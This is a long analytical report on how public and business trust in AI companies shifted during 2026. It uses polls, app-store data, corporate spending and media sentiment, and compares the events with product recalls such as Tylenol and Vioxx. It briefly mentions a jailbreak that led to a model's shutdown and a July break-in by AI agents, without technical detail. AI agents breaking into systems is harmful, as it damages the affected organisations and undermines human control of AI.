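YouGov (2026) has tracked AI brands in the United States daily since mid-January, so it has a baseline from before the refusal. It asks people who have used generative AI in the past month which tool they like or prefer using most. Between February and July, Claude gained 0.8 points, ChatGPT lost 5.9 and Gemini gained 6.8. Claude should have gained the most if people had been leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but Gemini did, in months when Google was promoting it heavily.

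YouGov (2026) found that British users' preference for Claude fell by 4.4 points between March and July, and their preference for ChatGPT by 5.0. The drop for Claude could mean that a surge of sympathy for Anthropic had faded, but the March sample may have had as few as 100 people. In a sample that small, a figure near 8% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so sampling error alone could explain the whole drop.

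Younger Americans' views changed more. The share of Gen Z adults who would consider using Claude rose from 14.2% in the first quarter to 28.1% in the second, according to YouGov figures in Search Engine Journal's *Gen Z Now Treats Claude And OpenAI Like Consumer Brands* (2026). The share for OpenAI rose from 10.1% to 22.1%. Claude's gain was only 1.9 points larger, which suggests that little of it was a reward for standing up to the Pentagon. Gen Z's trust in businesses' use of AI also fell the most of any group in Gallup's polls, so people can evidently consider using a chatbot without much trust in its maker.

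Only awareness clearly rose. Morning Consult found that awareness of Claude rose 13 points in the four months to May, a period that includes the Pentagon refusal. Press coverage of the dispute probably contributed, though Anthropic was also releasing and advertising products. By June, 51% of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT.

The only poll figure for the Fable 5 dispute is YouGov's from July, when users already had both models back (Fortune, 2026). Claude's preference score that month was slightly higher than in February, which suggests that the dispute did not drive away many people who already used AI. But preference mostly reflects which tool people find useful. Verasight asked only once whether people trusted Anthropic to judge its own model, and 14% did, so it is unknown whether that share changed after the shutdown.

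## App downloads, cancellations and business spending

Americans reacted to the Pentagon refusal more visibly in the app stores than in the polls. On Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, took the figure from estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% that Saturday. Claude's downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US chart.

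### What a one-day percentage leaves out

Many news outlets repeated the 295% figure, but Lee did not publish how many people had deleted the app. Similarweb, another tracking company, put daily use of ChatGPT's app at more than 20 million and Claude's at less than 2 million, according to the broadcaster KQ2. If 20,000 people normally deleted ChatGPT each day (an invented figure), a 295% rise would make that 79,000, or 0.4% of those 20 million. If the normal number were 100,000, the share would be about 2%.

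The "usual 9%" that Lee gave for comparison is the average change in uninstalls from one day to the next. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) mistakenly called it the app's average daily churn, which would mean that ChatGPT lost about a tenth of its users every day. Uninstalls can't have grown by 9% every day, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold in a month. The average can be positive even without overall growth. If uninstalls rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they end where they started, but the average change is about 8%. Daily uninstalls therefore probably varied a lot in normal times, though the 295% rise was still far outside the usual range.

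An average over several days is more reliable. From 28 February to 3 March, Lee found uninstalls running 200% above their average for the previous 30 days, which seems to mean three times the normal number, or twelve days' worth of uninstalls in four days. That is a real but small reaction for an app of this size. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use the website. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the one-day fall was probably due to people not working at the weekend.

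Similarweb's counts for Sunday 1 March, published in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, are less dramatic. ChatGPT had 312,210 downloads and Claude had 185,510. Claude's downloads rose 69%, or about 76,000, from the day before. ChatGPT's rose 3.7%, although Sensor Tower reported a 5% fall that day. For 2 March, the tracking company Appfigures estimated about 149,000 US downloads for Claude and 124,000 for ChatGPT, according to AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026). ChatGPT's downloads are unlikely to have fallen by more than half overnight, so Similarweb and Appfigures must be estimating or counting different things. All three trackers show a surge for Claude, but they disagree about whether ChatGPT's downloads fell much, or at all.

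### The Super Bowl and other causes

Claude was already climbing Apple's chart before the dispute became national news. It ranked 124th on 28 January. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the top ten for the first time on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude had stayed there ever since, but Lee's figures put it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. If Lee is right, interest from the advertisements was fading by the time Hegseth issued his ultimatum, and the dispute is the most likely cause of the jump to first place.

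The order of events also helps to separate the reaction to Anthropic's refusal from the reaction to OpenAI's deal. On the Friday, Claude's downloads jumped and ChatGPT's rose 14%. ChatGPT's downloads began to fall only on the Saturday, after news of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had spread. Over the two days, US downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, rose 9%, compared with an average of 2% a day over the previous month. Growing interest in chatbots generally can therefore explain only a little of Claude's gain. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing a user's "memory" from another chatbot, which made switching easier for people who already wanted to leave.

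QuitGPT, a campaign to abandon ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon deal. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) dates it to January. Axios reported that some supporters also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. IBTimes UK reported that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million pledges by 5 March, while Alberto, writing at about the same time, reported a claim of 2.5 million signatures. Both numbers come from the campaign itself, and a pledge takes little effort to sign.

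Even 2.5 million people would be less than 0.3% of the 900 million who used ChatGPT each week. Alberto considered what would happen if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying about $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is roughly 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. The boycott could embarrass OpenAI, but it would have had to be many times larger to hurt its finances.

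### From March to August

ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's chart on 9 March, nine days after Claude displaced it. Chart position depends on new downloads, so an app may fall in the chart while the people who downloaded it keep using it. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from Apptopia, a fourth tracking company, covers both downloads and continued use over a longer period.

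Claude's US downloads nearly tripled in March, to 7.4 million. Apptopia found that they had fallen 57% by August, to 3.2 million, while combined downloads of the eight leading chatbots had fallen 28%.

Claude's share of daily US users of leading chatbot apps rose from 1.5% in January to about 4% in February and 10% in March. It kept growing after the headlines stopped, reaching 13.1% in April, according to Apptopia, and roughly 17% in May. Claude's number of daily users peaked in June and was 12.4% lower by August, when its share was 14.4%. Part of the fall in share is because Apptopia added Meta AI, a large rival, to the comparison in its June figures.

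These totals don't show that the people who arrived in March stayed. Apptopia estimates that half of casual chatbot users drop out in any month, so many of the people using Claude in June may never have thought about the Pentagon dispute. The timing was different outside the United States. Nelson (2026), in *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, estimates that worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and that the app's monthly revenue was highest in May, at $92 million.

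Lasting damage to ChatGPT is harder to find. Its share of US daily users fell from 42% in February to 38.7% in March, but this may not be an effect of the boycott. The share had already fallen from 57% in August, Apptopia reported, and the loss in March was no bigger than the loss in February. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 8% in March and Gemini's rose 7%, but March has three more days than February, so downloads per day fell by about 2% for ChatGPT and 3% for Gemini. Over the whole month, ChatGPT's downloads held up as well as those of Gemini, which was not a target of the boycott.

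ChatGPT's app had 12% fewer daily users in the United States in May than at the start of the year, but ChatGPT grew worldwide. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in late February and 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of 29 September, though the later figure may include other products. nnewstech's *Sensor Tower 2026 Report* (2026), a blog post, gives mid-year estimates of 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude.

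Most people who took up Claude did not give up ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, according to Apptopia. If protest had driven most of Claude's growth, that share should have fallen. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after downloading Claude than in the 30 days before. In the other three pairings it tested, people who tried a second app spent more time in the first. The 13.5% figure probably understates the loss, because Apptopia measured time per daily user, which leaves out anyone who quit ChatGPT altogether.

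### How fast other boycotts and buycotts faded

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of Latin food, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a campaign to buy Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used shopping records to measure the net effect on sales.

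Their data covered 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020, with the date, price and quantity of each purchase. They matched the households to county results in the 2020 presidential election and adjusted for season, holidays, price changes and the pandemic's effect on food shopping. Goya's sales rose 22% in the two weeks after the remarks, and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. They could detect no increase after three weeks. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that 16.9% of the people who bought Goya in those two weeks were first-time buyers. According to SciTechDaily, most of these new customers came from Republican areas and did not keep buying. It also reports a modest boycott effect, lasting up to eight weeks, in heavily Democratic counties.

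News coverage of the Goya dispute was a poor guide to its effect on sales. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott, yet the buycott affected sales more than the boycott did. One reason is that only about 7% of American households regularly bought Goya, so few people could boycott it, while any shopper could buy a can of beans in support. The situation was different in February 2026, when about seven times as many US adults had used ChatGPT as had used Claude, according to the Pew Research Center survey. A boycott of ChatGPT therefore had far more potential participants than the Goya boycott did. This makes its small effect on the March figures more significant.

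Other cases mostly point the same way. In a *Rejoinder* to comments on their paper, Liaukonytė and colleagues examined the January 2022 campaign against the music service Spotify over the podcaster Joe Rogan. Using card payments by a panel of 1.56 million Americans, they found no loss of paying subscribers in the following eight weeks. The *Rejoinder* also cites two studies of chief executives who spoke out for gun control, in which the effects on customers disappeared within eight to ten weeks.

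Conway and Boxell's *Consuming Values* (2024) found longer-lasting effects across 117 controversial stances by companies. It used payment-card data covering about a fifth of US consumption, and compared spending at each company with a prediction based on its past sales and on spending at thousands of other firms. After the best-known stances, the customers most likely to agree spent 19% more in the first month, and those most likely to disagree spent 11% less. The gap narrowed but remained a year later. A net rise in sales can therefore disappear within weeks while supporters and opponents continue to spend slightly differently. The Goya study was less able to detect such a difference because it covered one company and measured politics by county.

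By these standards, a buycott would explain Claude's nine days at the top of the chart, but not its growth until June. In a comment on the Goya paper, Bronnenberg and Dubé argued that a political row also works as advertising. Liaukonytė and colleagues accepted that they could not rule this out, but reasoned that a pure advertising effect should last longer than the three weeks they observed. The same reasoning suggests that the dispute helped Claude in the longer term through publicity, by introducing a little-known product to people who then found it useful, whatever they thought of the company's principles.

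The 2023 boycott of Bud Light, which followed the brand's promotion with a transgender influencer, is an exception. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) covered it three months after it began. Drinkers can easily switch to a similar beer, and their friends can see what they order. Switching chatbots is harder because users may have years of saved conversations, and it is less visible because nobody sees which app they open. Chatbots are closer to Spotify in both respects, so the QuitGPT organisers had a harder task than Bud Light's critics.

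### What businesses paid for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US businesses, publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI company. The figures come from payments, so they leave out free use and employees' personal accounts.

| Month of 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's gain in the month | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 2.8 points | 35.9% |
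| February | 24.4% | 4.9 points | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 points | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 points | 32.3% |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | 2.5 points | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 1.4 points | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 1.1 points | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 0.3 points | 39.8% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). The apparent jump in May is mostly due to a change of method, which Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes. The monthly gains are therefore the better guide. They peaked in March and have shrunk every month since.

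March was the first full month after the blacklisting, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded in *What drives AI adoption?* that businesses had "shrugged it off". That is true, but most of these firms had little to fear from the designation, which was aimed at military suppliers and which a judge had temporarily blocked by the time Kharazian wrote. The figures are also poor evidence that the refusal attracted business customers, because Anthropic's adoption was already accelerating in January and February, and Trump's order came at the end of February.

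Kharazian did think image mattered. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* points out that OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper than Anthropic's and about as good, yet Anthropic won around 70% of first-time buyers choosing between the two. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly because of the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal. This could be true of start-ups whose founders pick their own software, but the backlash can't explain a lead that Anthropic had mostly built before the deal. Programmers can also strongly prefer one tool over another even when the two score the same on a benchmark.

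A company's purchase is weak evidence of trust for other reasons too. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp were also paying OpenAI in January, so buying from one company rarely meant rejecting the other. The person who signs the contract seldom uses the product, and neither the signer nor the user has to believe the supplier's public statements about safety. Investors also influence purchases, as 80% of firms backed by venture capital paid for AI in March, compared with 45% of firms without venture or private-equity backing. Anthropic gained 3.8 points in April while its customers were complaining about outages, usage limits and worse results, so they evidently needed the product enough to put up with these problems.

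Ramp's customers are also keener on technology than most businesses, as Ramp acknowledges. Its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives an overall AI adoption rate of 50.4% among them, while the government's survey found 18.9% among all US businesses.

### Looking for the Fable 5 dispute

The number of Americans using the Claude app each day peaked in June, the month of the dispute. ChatGPT's daily users fell 1.7% that month, but its share rose for the first time in eleven months because other apps lost more. This was above all true of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose share fell from 10.6% to 8.7%.

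Claude's daily users then fell by about 6% in July and 7% in August. A delayed loss of trust could explain this, but use of chatbot apps in general had been shrinking since May, and Claude had grown so fast that some of its newest users were bound to stop using it. Still, its August decline was about twice that of the leading apps as a group (3.4%, excluding Microsoft's Copilot), and Apptopia's figures don't show why. Monthly figures would also miss a dip of a week or two. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and left customers with Anthropic's other models, so many casual users may not have noticed it.

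Businesses did not pull back either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows Anthropic gaining 1.4 points in June. That was less than in May, but the gains had been shrinking since April. Growth had almost stopped by August, when Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found AI adoption slowing in general and businesses turning to cheaper models.

The one disappointing figure was Fable 5's share of Anthropic's sales to businesses. In the month after the model came back, it made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship model made up 25% of OpenAI's. Kharazian blamed Fable 5's price, about twice that of the OpenAI model. Price is probably the main reason, but a cautious manager might also hesitate to build a product on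 a model that the government had effectively switched off three days after its release, even if the manager believed everything Anthropic had said about the jailbreak.

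## News coverage and online sentiment

Within days of the Pentagon refusal, reporters had figures on how people online had reacted. Software companies produce these figures from text that people have already published. The figures can date a reaction to within a few days, which most polls cannot, but they are weak evidence of how many people share it.

### How software turns posts into a score

Analysts collect posts or articles from a chosen period that match a set of search words, and software labels the sentiment of each one. The usual summary is net sentiment, the positive share minus the negative share, like the net scores in polls. *Narrative Risk in the AI Era* (Sengupta, 2026) reports an analysis of press coverage of the Pentagon dispute by Agility PR Solutions, a media-monitoring company. Coverage of Anthropic was 24% positive and 10% negative, a net score of +14, while coverage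 of OpenAI was 7% positive and 24% negative, a net score of −17.

Net scores leave out neutral items, which made up 66% of the coverage of each company. A company with 57% positive and 43% negative coverage would also score +14, though none of its coverage would be neutral. Sengupta does not give the number of articles, and the shares for OpenAI add up to only 97%, so the direction of the 31-point gap is more reliable than its exact size.

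Sentiment labels can be wrong. Pulsar's *ChatGPT ad vs Claude Ad test* (2026) covers more than 130,000 online conversations about advertising and the two chatbots. One user wrote that Anthropic had "buried" OpenAI with its Super Bowl advertisement. Pulsar, which analyses social media for businesses, ranked this post third among the most visible positive posts about Claude, and also third among those about ChatGPT. It acknowledges that its software labels admiration for an attack on OpenAI as positive.

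Pulsar has promoted its software as a search engine for public opinion. Pulsar's *Getting Started with Narratives AI* explained that the "public" results came from the social network X, with other networks to follow, and the "media" results came from online news sites. The "public" results therefore left out people who never posted on X.

A sentiment score can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 60 admirers and 40 critics of a company each post about it once a week. If a dispute leads the admirers to post twice a week while the critics still post once, the positive share of posts rises from 60% to 75%.

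### Pulsar's figures for the Pentagon refusal

Digiday published Pulsar's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how positively people talked about Anthropic and OpenAI from 20 February to 4 March. After Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 and OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap grew from 5.7 points (Digiday wrote 4, apparently by mistake) to 14.6.

The gap grew by 8.9 points, of which 6.2 came from OpenAI's fall and 2.7 from Anthropic's rise. About 70% of the change therefore looks more like a penalty for OpenAI, although Digiday presented it as a reward for Anthropic's refusal. Consistent with this, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*, an Associated Press story.

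Anthropic's gain may be larger than 2.7 points because the "before" period includes the days after Hegseth's ultimatum, when people were already taking sides. It may also be normal variation, since Digiday gave no margin of error and did not explain how Pulsar calculates the score. There is no score for an uninvolved company, such as Google, for comparison. The figures stop five days after the deal, so they cannot show how long the lead lasted.

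Pulsar got the opposite result for almost the same days when it studied advertising. In the week of 1 March, net sentiment was −10.9 for Claude and +6.4 for ChatGPT. It was Claude's only negative week out of sixteen. Pulsar attributes Claude's score to Anthropic's release of a tool for managing advertisements, a month after the company had mocked ChatGPT for carrying them. Some of the most visible negative posts instead accused Anthropic of helping the US military attack Iran, objecting to its work for the Pentagon rather than its defiance.

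Claude's lead in the advertising study fell from 59.9 points in the week of 22 March to 8.6 points in the week of 17 May. Most of the drop came from marketers warming to ChatGPT's advertisements, so the smaller lead does not by itself show that goodwill from the Pentagon refusal was wearing off.

### How the press told the two clashes

Reporters often presented Anthropic's February dispute with the Pentagon as a company holding to its principles. The Associated Press called it a "moral stand" in the first sentence of its story and quoted critics further down. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed with Amodei that chatbots are too unreliable for weapons, but said he had "caused this mess" with years of hype. She blamed Anthropic and the Pentagon equally.

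The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* complained that much of the coverage accepted Anthropic's account, and noted that the company had paid more than $1 billion in a class action over its use of books. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic's loosening of its own safety policy, which Axios called a "remarkable reversal", was far less prominent than the ultimatum. The broader claim that the press was credulous is harder to reconcile with Agility's figures, since two-thirds of the coverage of Anthropic was neutral and much of it dealt with the legal timeline.

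In June, writers disagreed about who had behaved badly. Mike Masnick, on the technology blog Techdirt, described the shutdown of Fable 5 as an effective ban without due process. He said investors who had warned that President Biden would kill powerful AI models applauded or kept quiet when Trump did so. Reason interpreted the shutdown as payback. But *Anthropic's Actions Speak Much Louder Than Words* (Sheehan, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, presented Anthropic's conduct as a challenge to US policy at a time of competition with China.

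Several articles criticised both sides. Masnick mocked Amodei for publishing a plan for AI regulation days before the government shut down his model. Fortune (2026) faulted Anthropic in its headline for not playing by the Trump administration's rules, but described the administration's actions against the company as unprecedented and a potential threat to its existence.

Masnick also reported that the researchers who found the jailbreak worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and that Amazon had alerted the government. This fits neither story well. An investor has little reason to invent a danger in a product it profits from, so the warning is more believable, but that doesn't settle how serious the jailbreak was or whether officials overreacted.

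The February story was easier to report because everyone agreed on what Anthropic had done. In June, reporters without access to the jailbreak could do little to help readers choose between the two accounts. This may be one reason most people told Verasight they did not know enough to have an opinion.

Media abroad covered the June dispute as a story about dependence on the United States. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), written for the media-measurement firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Restrictions on exports of Anthropic's models made up 17% of the coverage of the main topics in AI sovereignty (a country's control over the AI it relies on). The US government imposed those restrictions only on 12 June, so most of that coverage probably appeared in the last three weeks of the six months studied.

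### From two companies to a whole industry

Anthropic became much more prominent in news coverage in the first half of 2026. In 2025 it received 4% of the coverage of AI companies and OpenAI 22%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which drew on 12,000 articles. Sanchis puts their shares for the first half of 2026 at 17% and 21%. She concludes that Anthropic's message about safety truly resonated only after its clashes with the government. The coverage figures measure how often outlets wrote about Anthropic, so they are not evidence that readers believed the company. CARMA scored the tone of coverage about AI, not about Anthropic, so its examples of negative headlines include a news explainer about the Pentagon dispute.

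Some writers had treated the February dispute as a wider failure from the start. On 3 March, Fortune ran a headline saying that "we all failed" the first real test of controlling powerful AI. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) made a similar argument later that month. But many reporters continued to focus on famous people in AI. In June, Roth's *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (2026) criticised reports on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for ignoring the people whose futures were at stake.

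*AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarises CARMA's analysis of 3,481 articles from July to September. The analysis found that coverage of the Hugging Face break-in in July started as a cybersecurity story and grew into one about systems that humans cannot control. The table combines CARMA's figures for three periods.

| Share of AI coverage | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
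|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced | 26% | 12% | 32% |
| Factual or negative | 17% | 41% | 36% |
| Presents AI as an opportunity | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| Presents AI as a risk or harm | 28% | 33% | 41% |

Positive coverage fell by 15 points in the summer, but factual and negative coverage together also fell by 5. Articles moved into the balanced category, which does not show that the press turned against AI. The balanced share also halved and then nearly tripled within a year, which suggests that coders have trouble distinguishing it from adjacent categories. The steady growth in coverage of AI as a risk is more convincing evidence that the press became more critical.

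CARMA also classified the emotions in each article. Fear rose from 25% in the first half of the year to 38% in September, overtaking excitement, which barely changed (31% to 32%). The share of the remaining emotions, such as trust and anger, fell.

By November, reporters were describing an industry-wide crisis. On 14 November, *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) grouped safety scares, political defeats, falling technology shares and executive scandals under the headline "AI's trust collapse". Anthropic appeared beside OpenAI as a company that was investigating security incidents and whose stock market valuation might disappoint. The distinction between the company that refused and the company that signed had largely disappeared. If Longoni and colleagues are right that people generalise more readily when they blame the technology, this kind of coverage should make it harder for any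 AI company to earn trust by behaving differently.

Pandey cited voters' rejection of data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures as evidence of the public's mood. That is strong evidence of opposition to data centres, but Quinnipiac had already found in its polls that such opposition could grow while general opinion of AI stayed the same. "Collapse" is too strong a word for what polls had shown by then.

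### What researchers have found in AI news

Academic studies are slower than commercial trackers but usually explain their methods better. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 48,201 articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They kept the 8,924 that were mainly about AI and added 4,000 others from the same search for comparison. Two language models then labelled the tone of each article and wrote down its moral, the lesson a reader might take from it.

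North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. North American articles on the other subjects in the sample had a 40.8% chance, so much of the negativity in North American AI coverage seems to reflect the negativity of North American news in general. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for the articles' more negative tone.

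The study ends well before the disputes of 2026, and the two models' results for which moral keywords were most common matched only loosely. Still, it gives a reason not to treat every negative article as a judgment on AI companies.

Tone also depends on whom reporters quote. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US daily newspapers, found generally cautious coverage that became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles by the type of AI risk they described and found that the share of each type differed between countries, except for privacy and security. CARMA's global averages may therefore not match what readers in any one country see.

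Incident databases collect reports of harm caused by AI, mostly from English-language news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that surprising or controversial incidents are the most likely to reach the press, and it does not treat the number of reports about an incident as a key factor. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that such databases favour sudden, legally visible events over harms that build up slowly. The same bias probably helps explain why a break-in by AI agents got so much more attention than a company's revised safety policy. It also means that a rising incident count can reflect more reporting as well as more harm.

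### Does coverage cause distrust or follow it?

Almost everyone who learned about either clash must have done so through the news or from someone who had followed it, so any public reaction depended on coverage. But the timing suggests that the tone of that coverage had no large effect on people's opinions. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives rose between spring 2025 and spring 2026, although CARMA rated most AI coverage in 2025 as positive. Coverage became much less positive over the following summer, but the poll figure barely changed.

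That comparison is rough because it sets American opinion beside worldwide coverage. Sanchis provides a closer match because CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. The share who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, while signs of trust in AI fell from 35% to 26% in media coverage. More than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with autonomous weapons, despite overwhelmingly negative coverage of them. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience of AI now matters more than headlines. That is plausible, but the survey asked about AI in general, and people can feel at ease with a chatbot while doubting the company behind it.

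Some coverage reports a public reaction that has already begun. Part of the favourable coverage that Agility found for Anthropic, for example, described Claude's rise to the top of the download chart. Sengupta describes how the media turned the 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls into a story of mass exodus, and the Atlantic Council then cited the same percentage as a sign of public distrust. In this way, a small movement among app users can become national news, which may persuade more people to join in.

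Coverage seems to have affected which companies people had heard of more than which ones they trusted. Anthropic's share of company coverage had more than quadrupled by June, and awareness of Claude rose that spring. Yet in March and April, when the Pentagon dispute was still in the news, most US adults in Morning Consult's tracker had no opinion of Anthropic.

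## Medicine withdrawals and vaccine pauses

The disputes of 2026 are too recent to show how trust changes over several years, but medicine has a longer record. Patients take drugs they cannot test, much as people use chatbots they cannot inspect. Companies and regulators have withdrawn drugs for very different reasons.

### Tylenol and the outside poisoner

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's share of the US painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%. A year later the brand had regained more than 80% of its old share, or at least 28% of the market, according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983). Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) puts the share at 37% before the deaths, 7% after and 30% a year later.

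Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, had unusually little trust to repair after the poisonings, although business schools still teach the case as a model of trust repair. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) describes how the company established its innocence within about a day. The first victims' capsules came from a factory in Pennsylvania and a later victim's came from one in Texas. Poisoning at both plants was almost impossible, so the tampering must have happened in Chicago. The company therefore had no incompetence or dishonesty to answer for, apart from selling bottles that anyone could open and close again, as its competitors also did.

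Six weeks after the first deaths, the company also announced a package with three seals. Shoppers could check the seals themselves, so they did not need to trust the company as much as before, but nobody can check a chatbot's safeguards that way.

Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles and put the cost at $100 million. Time wrote that the company's chairman, James Burke, did this against the advice of government agents. The FBI feared that a recall would encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, feared it would spread panic. Moore's account, published weeks after the events, is less heroic, because the FDA came to support a full recall after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. Still, the company had wanted more caution than officials did, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and was willing to pay for the recall.

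Tylenol's maker was not to blame for the deaths, but its sales still fell at first. In the company's surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said the maker was not responsible, but 61% said they were unlikely to buy the strongest capsules again. Half said the same about the tablets, although nobody had poisoned any tablets. Many of these people must have changed their minds within the year, so what customers say during a scare is a poor forecast of what they will buy later.

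Moore reported that regular users were much more willing to return than occasional ones. Brands without loyal users may not get the same chance. In 1986 a cyanide hoax hit Encaprin, an aspirin that Procter & Gamble had launched only two years earlier, and its sales never recovered. Spending also helped Tylenol. Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* put the cost of the recall and relaunch at $300 million, so the market share partly reflects advertising. The article came out after another woman had died from a poisoned capsule. This time Tylenol's maker abandoned capsules altogether, a decision the woman's mother called "three years too late."

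Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market loss greatly exceeded both the direct costs of its recall and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. *Brand Names* (Klein, 2021) puts the loss at $2 billion, almost ten times the direct costs.

### Vioxx and what Merck knew

Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, on 30 September 2004. One of its own trials had found that people who took the drug for more than 18 months had about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke as people on a placebo. Vioxx had earned Merck $2.5 billion the year before, and the company said it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. The withdrawal appeared to be a costly signal of good intentions, like the Tylenol recall.

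Attention soon turned to what Merck had known earlier. A trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, announced that the article had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients, and that at least two of its authors had known about them months before publication. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, had already told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused around 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and he blamed his own agency as well as Merck.

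These disclosures changed how the withdrawal looked. A company that stops selling a drug as soon as it learns of a danger has at worst been incompetent. If it had reason to worry for four years and kept explaining the worry away, people will suspect a lack of integrity, and the withdrawal will do little to restore their trust.

Merck's shares fell 27% in a day and took about two years to recover. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to a charge over how it had marketed Vioxx. Shareholders who accused it of hiding the risk did not settle until 2016. These settlements reflect legal liability more than public trust, but they show how long a dispute over what a company knew can last. Merck was still paying for Vioxx after eleven years, whereas Tylenol was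 selling well again within a year.

Sales of Merck's other products held up much better than its reputation for candour. The company's total sales fell by about 4% in 2005, from $22.9 billion to $22.0 billion. The drop was smaller than Vioxx's sales in the nine months of 2004 before the withdrawal, so sales of everything else rose slightly. Doctors choose prescription drugs, patients often have no good substitute, and few people know which company makes their pills. Businesses that buy AI models are in a similar position, which is another reason not to treat their spending as a sign of trust.

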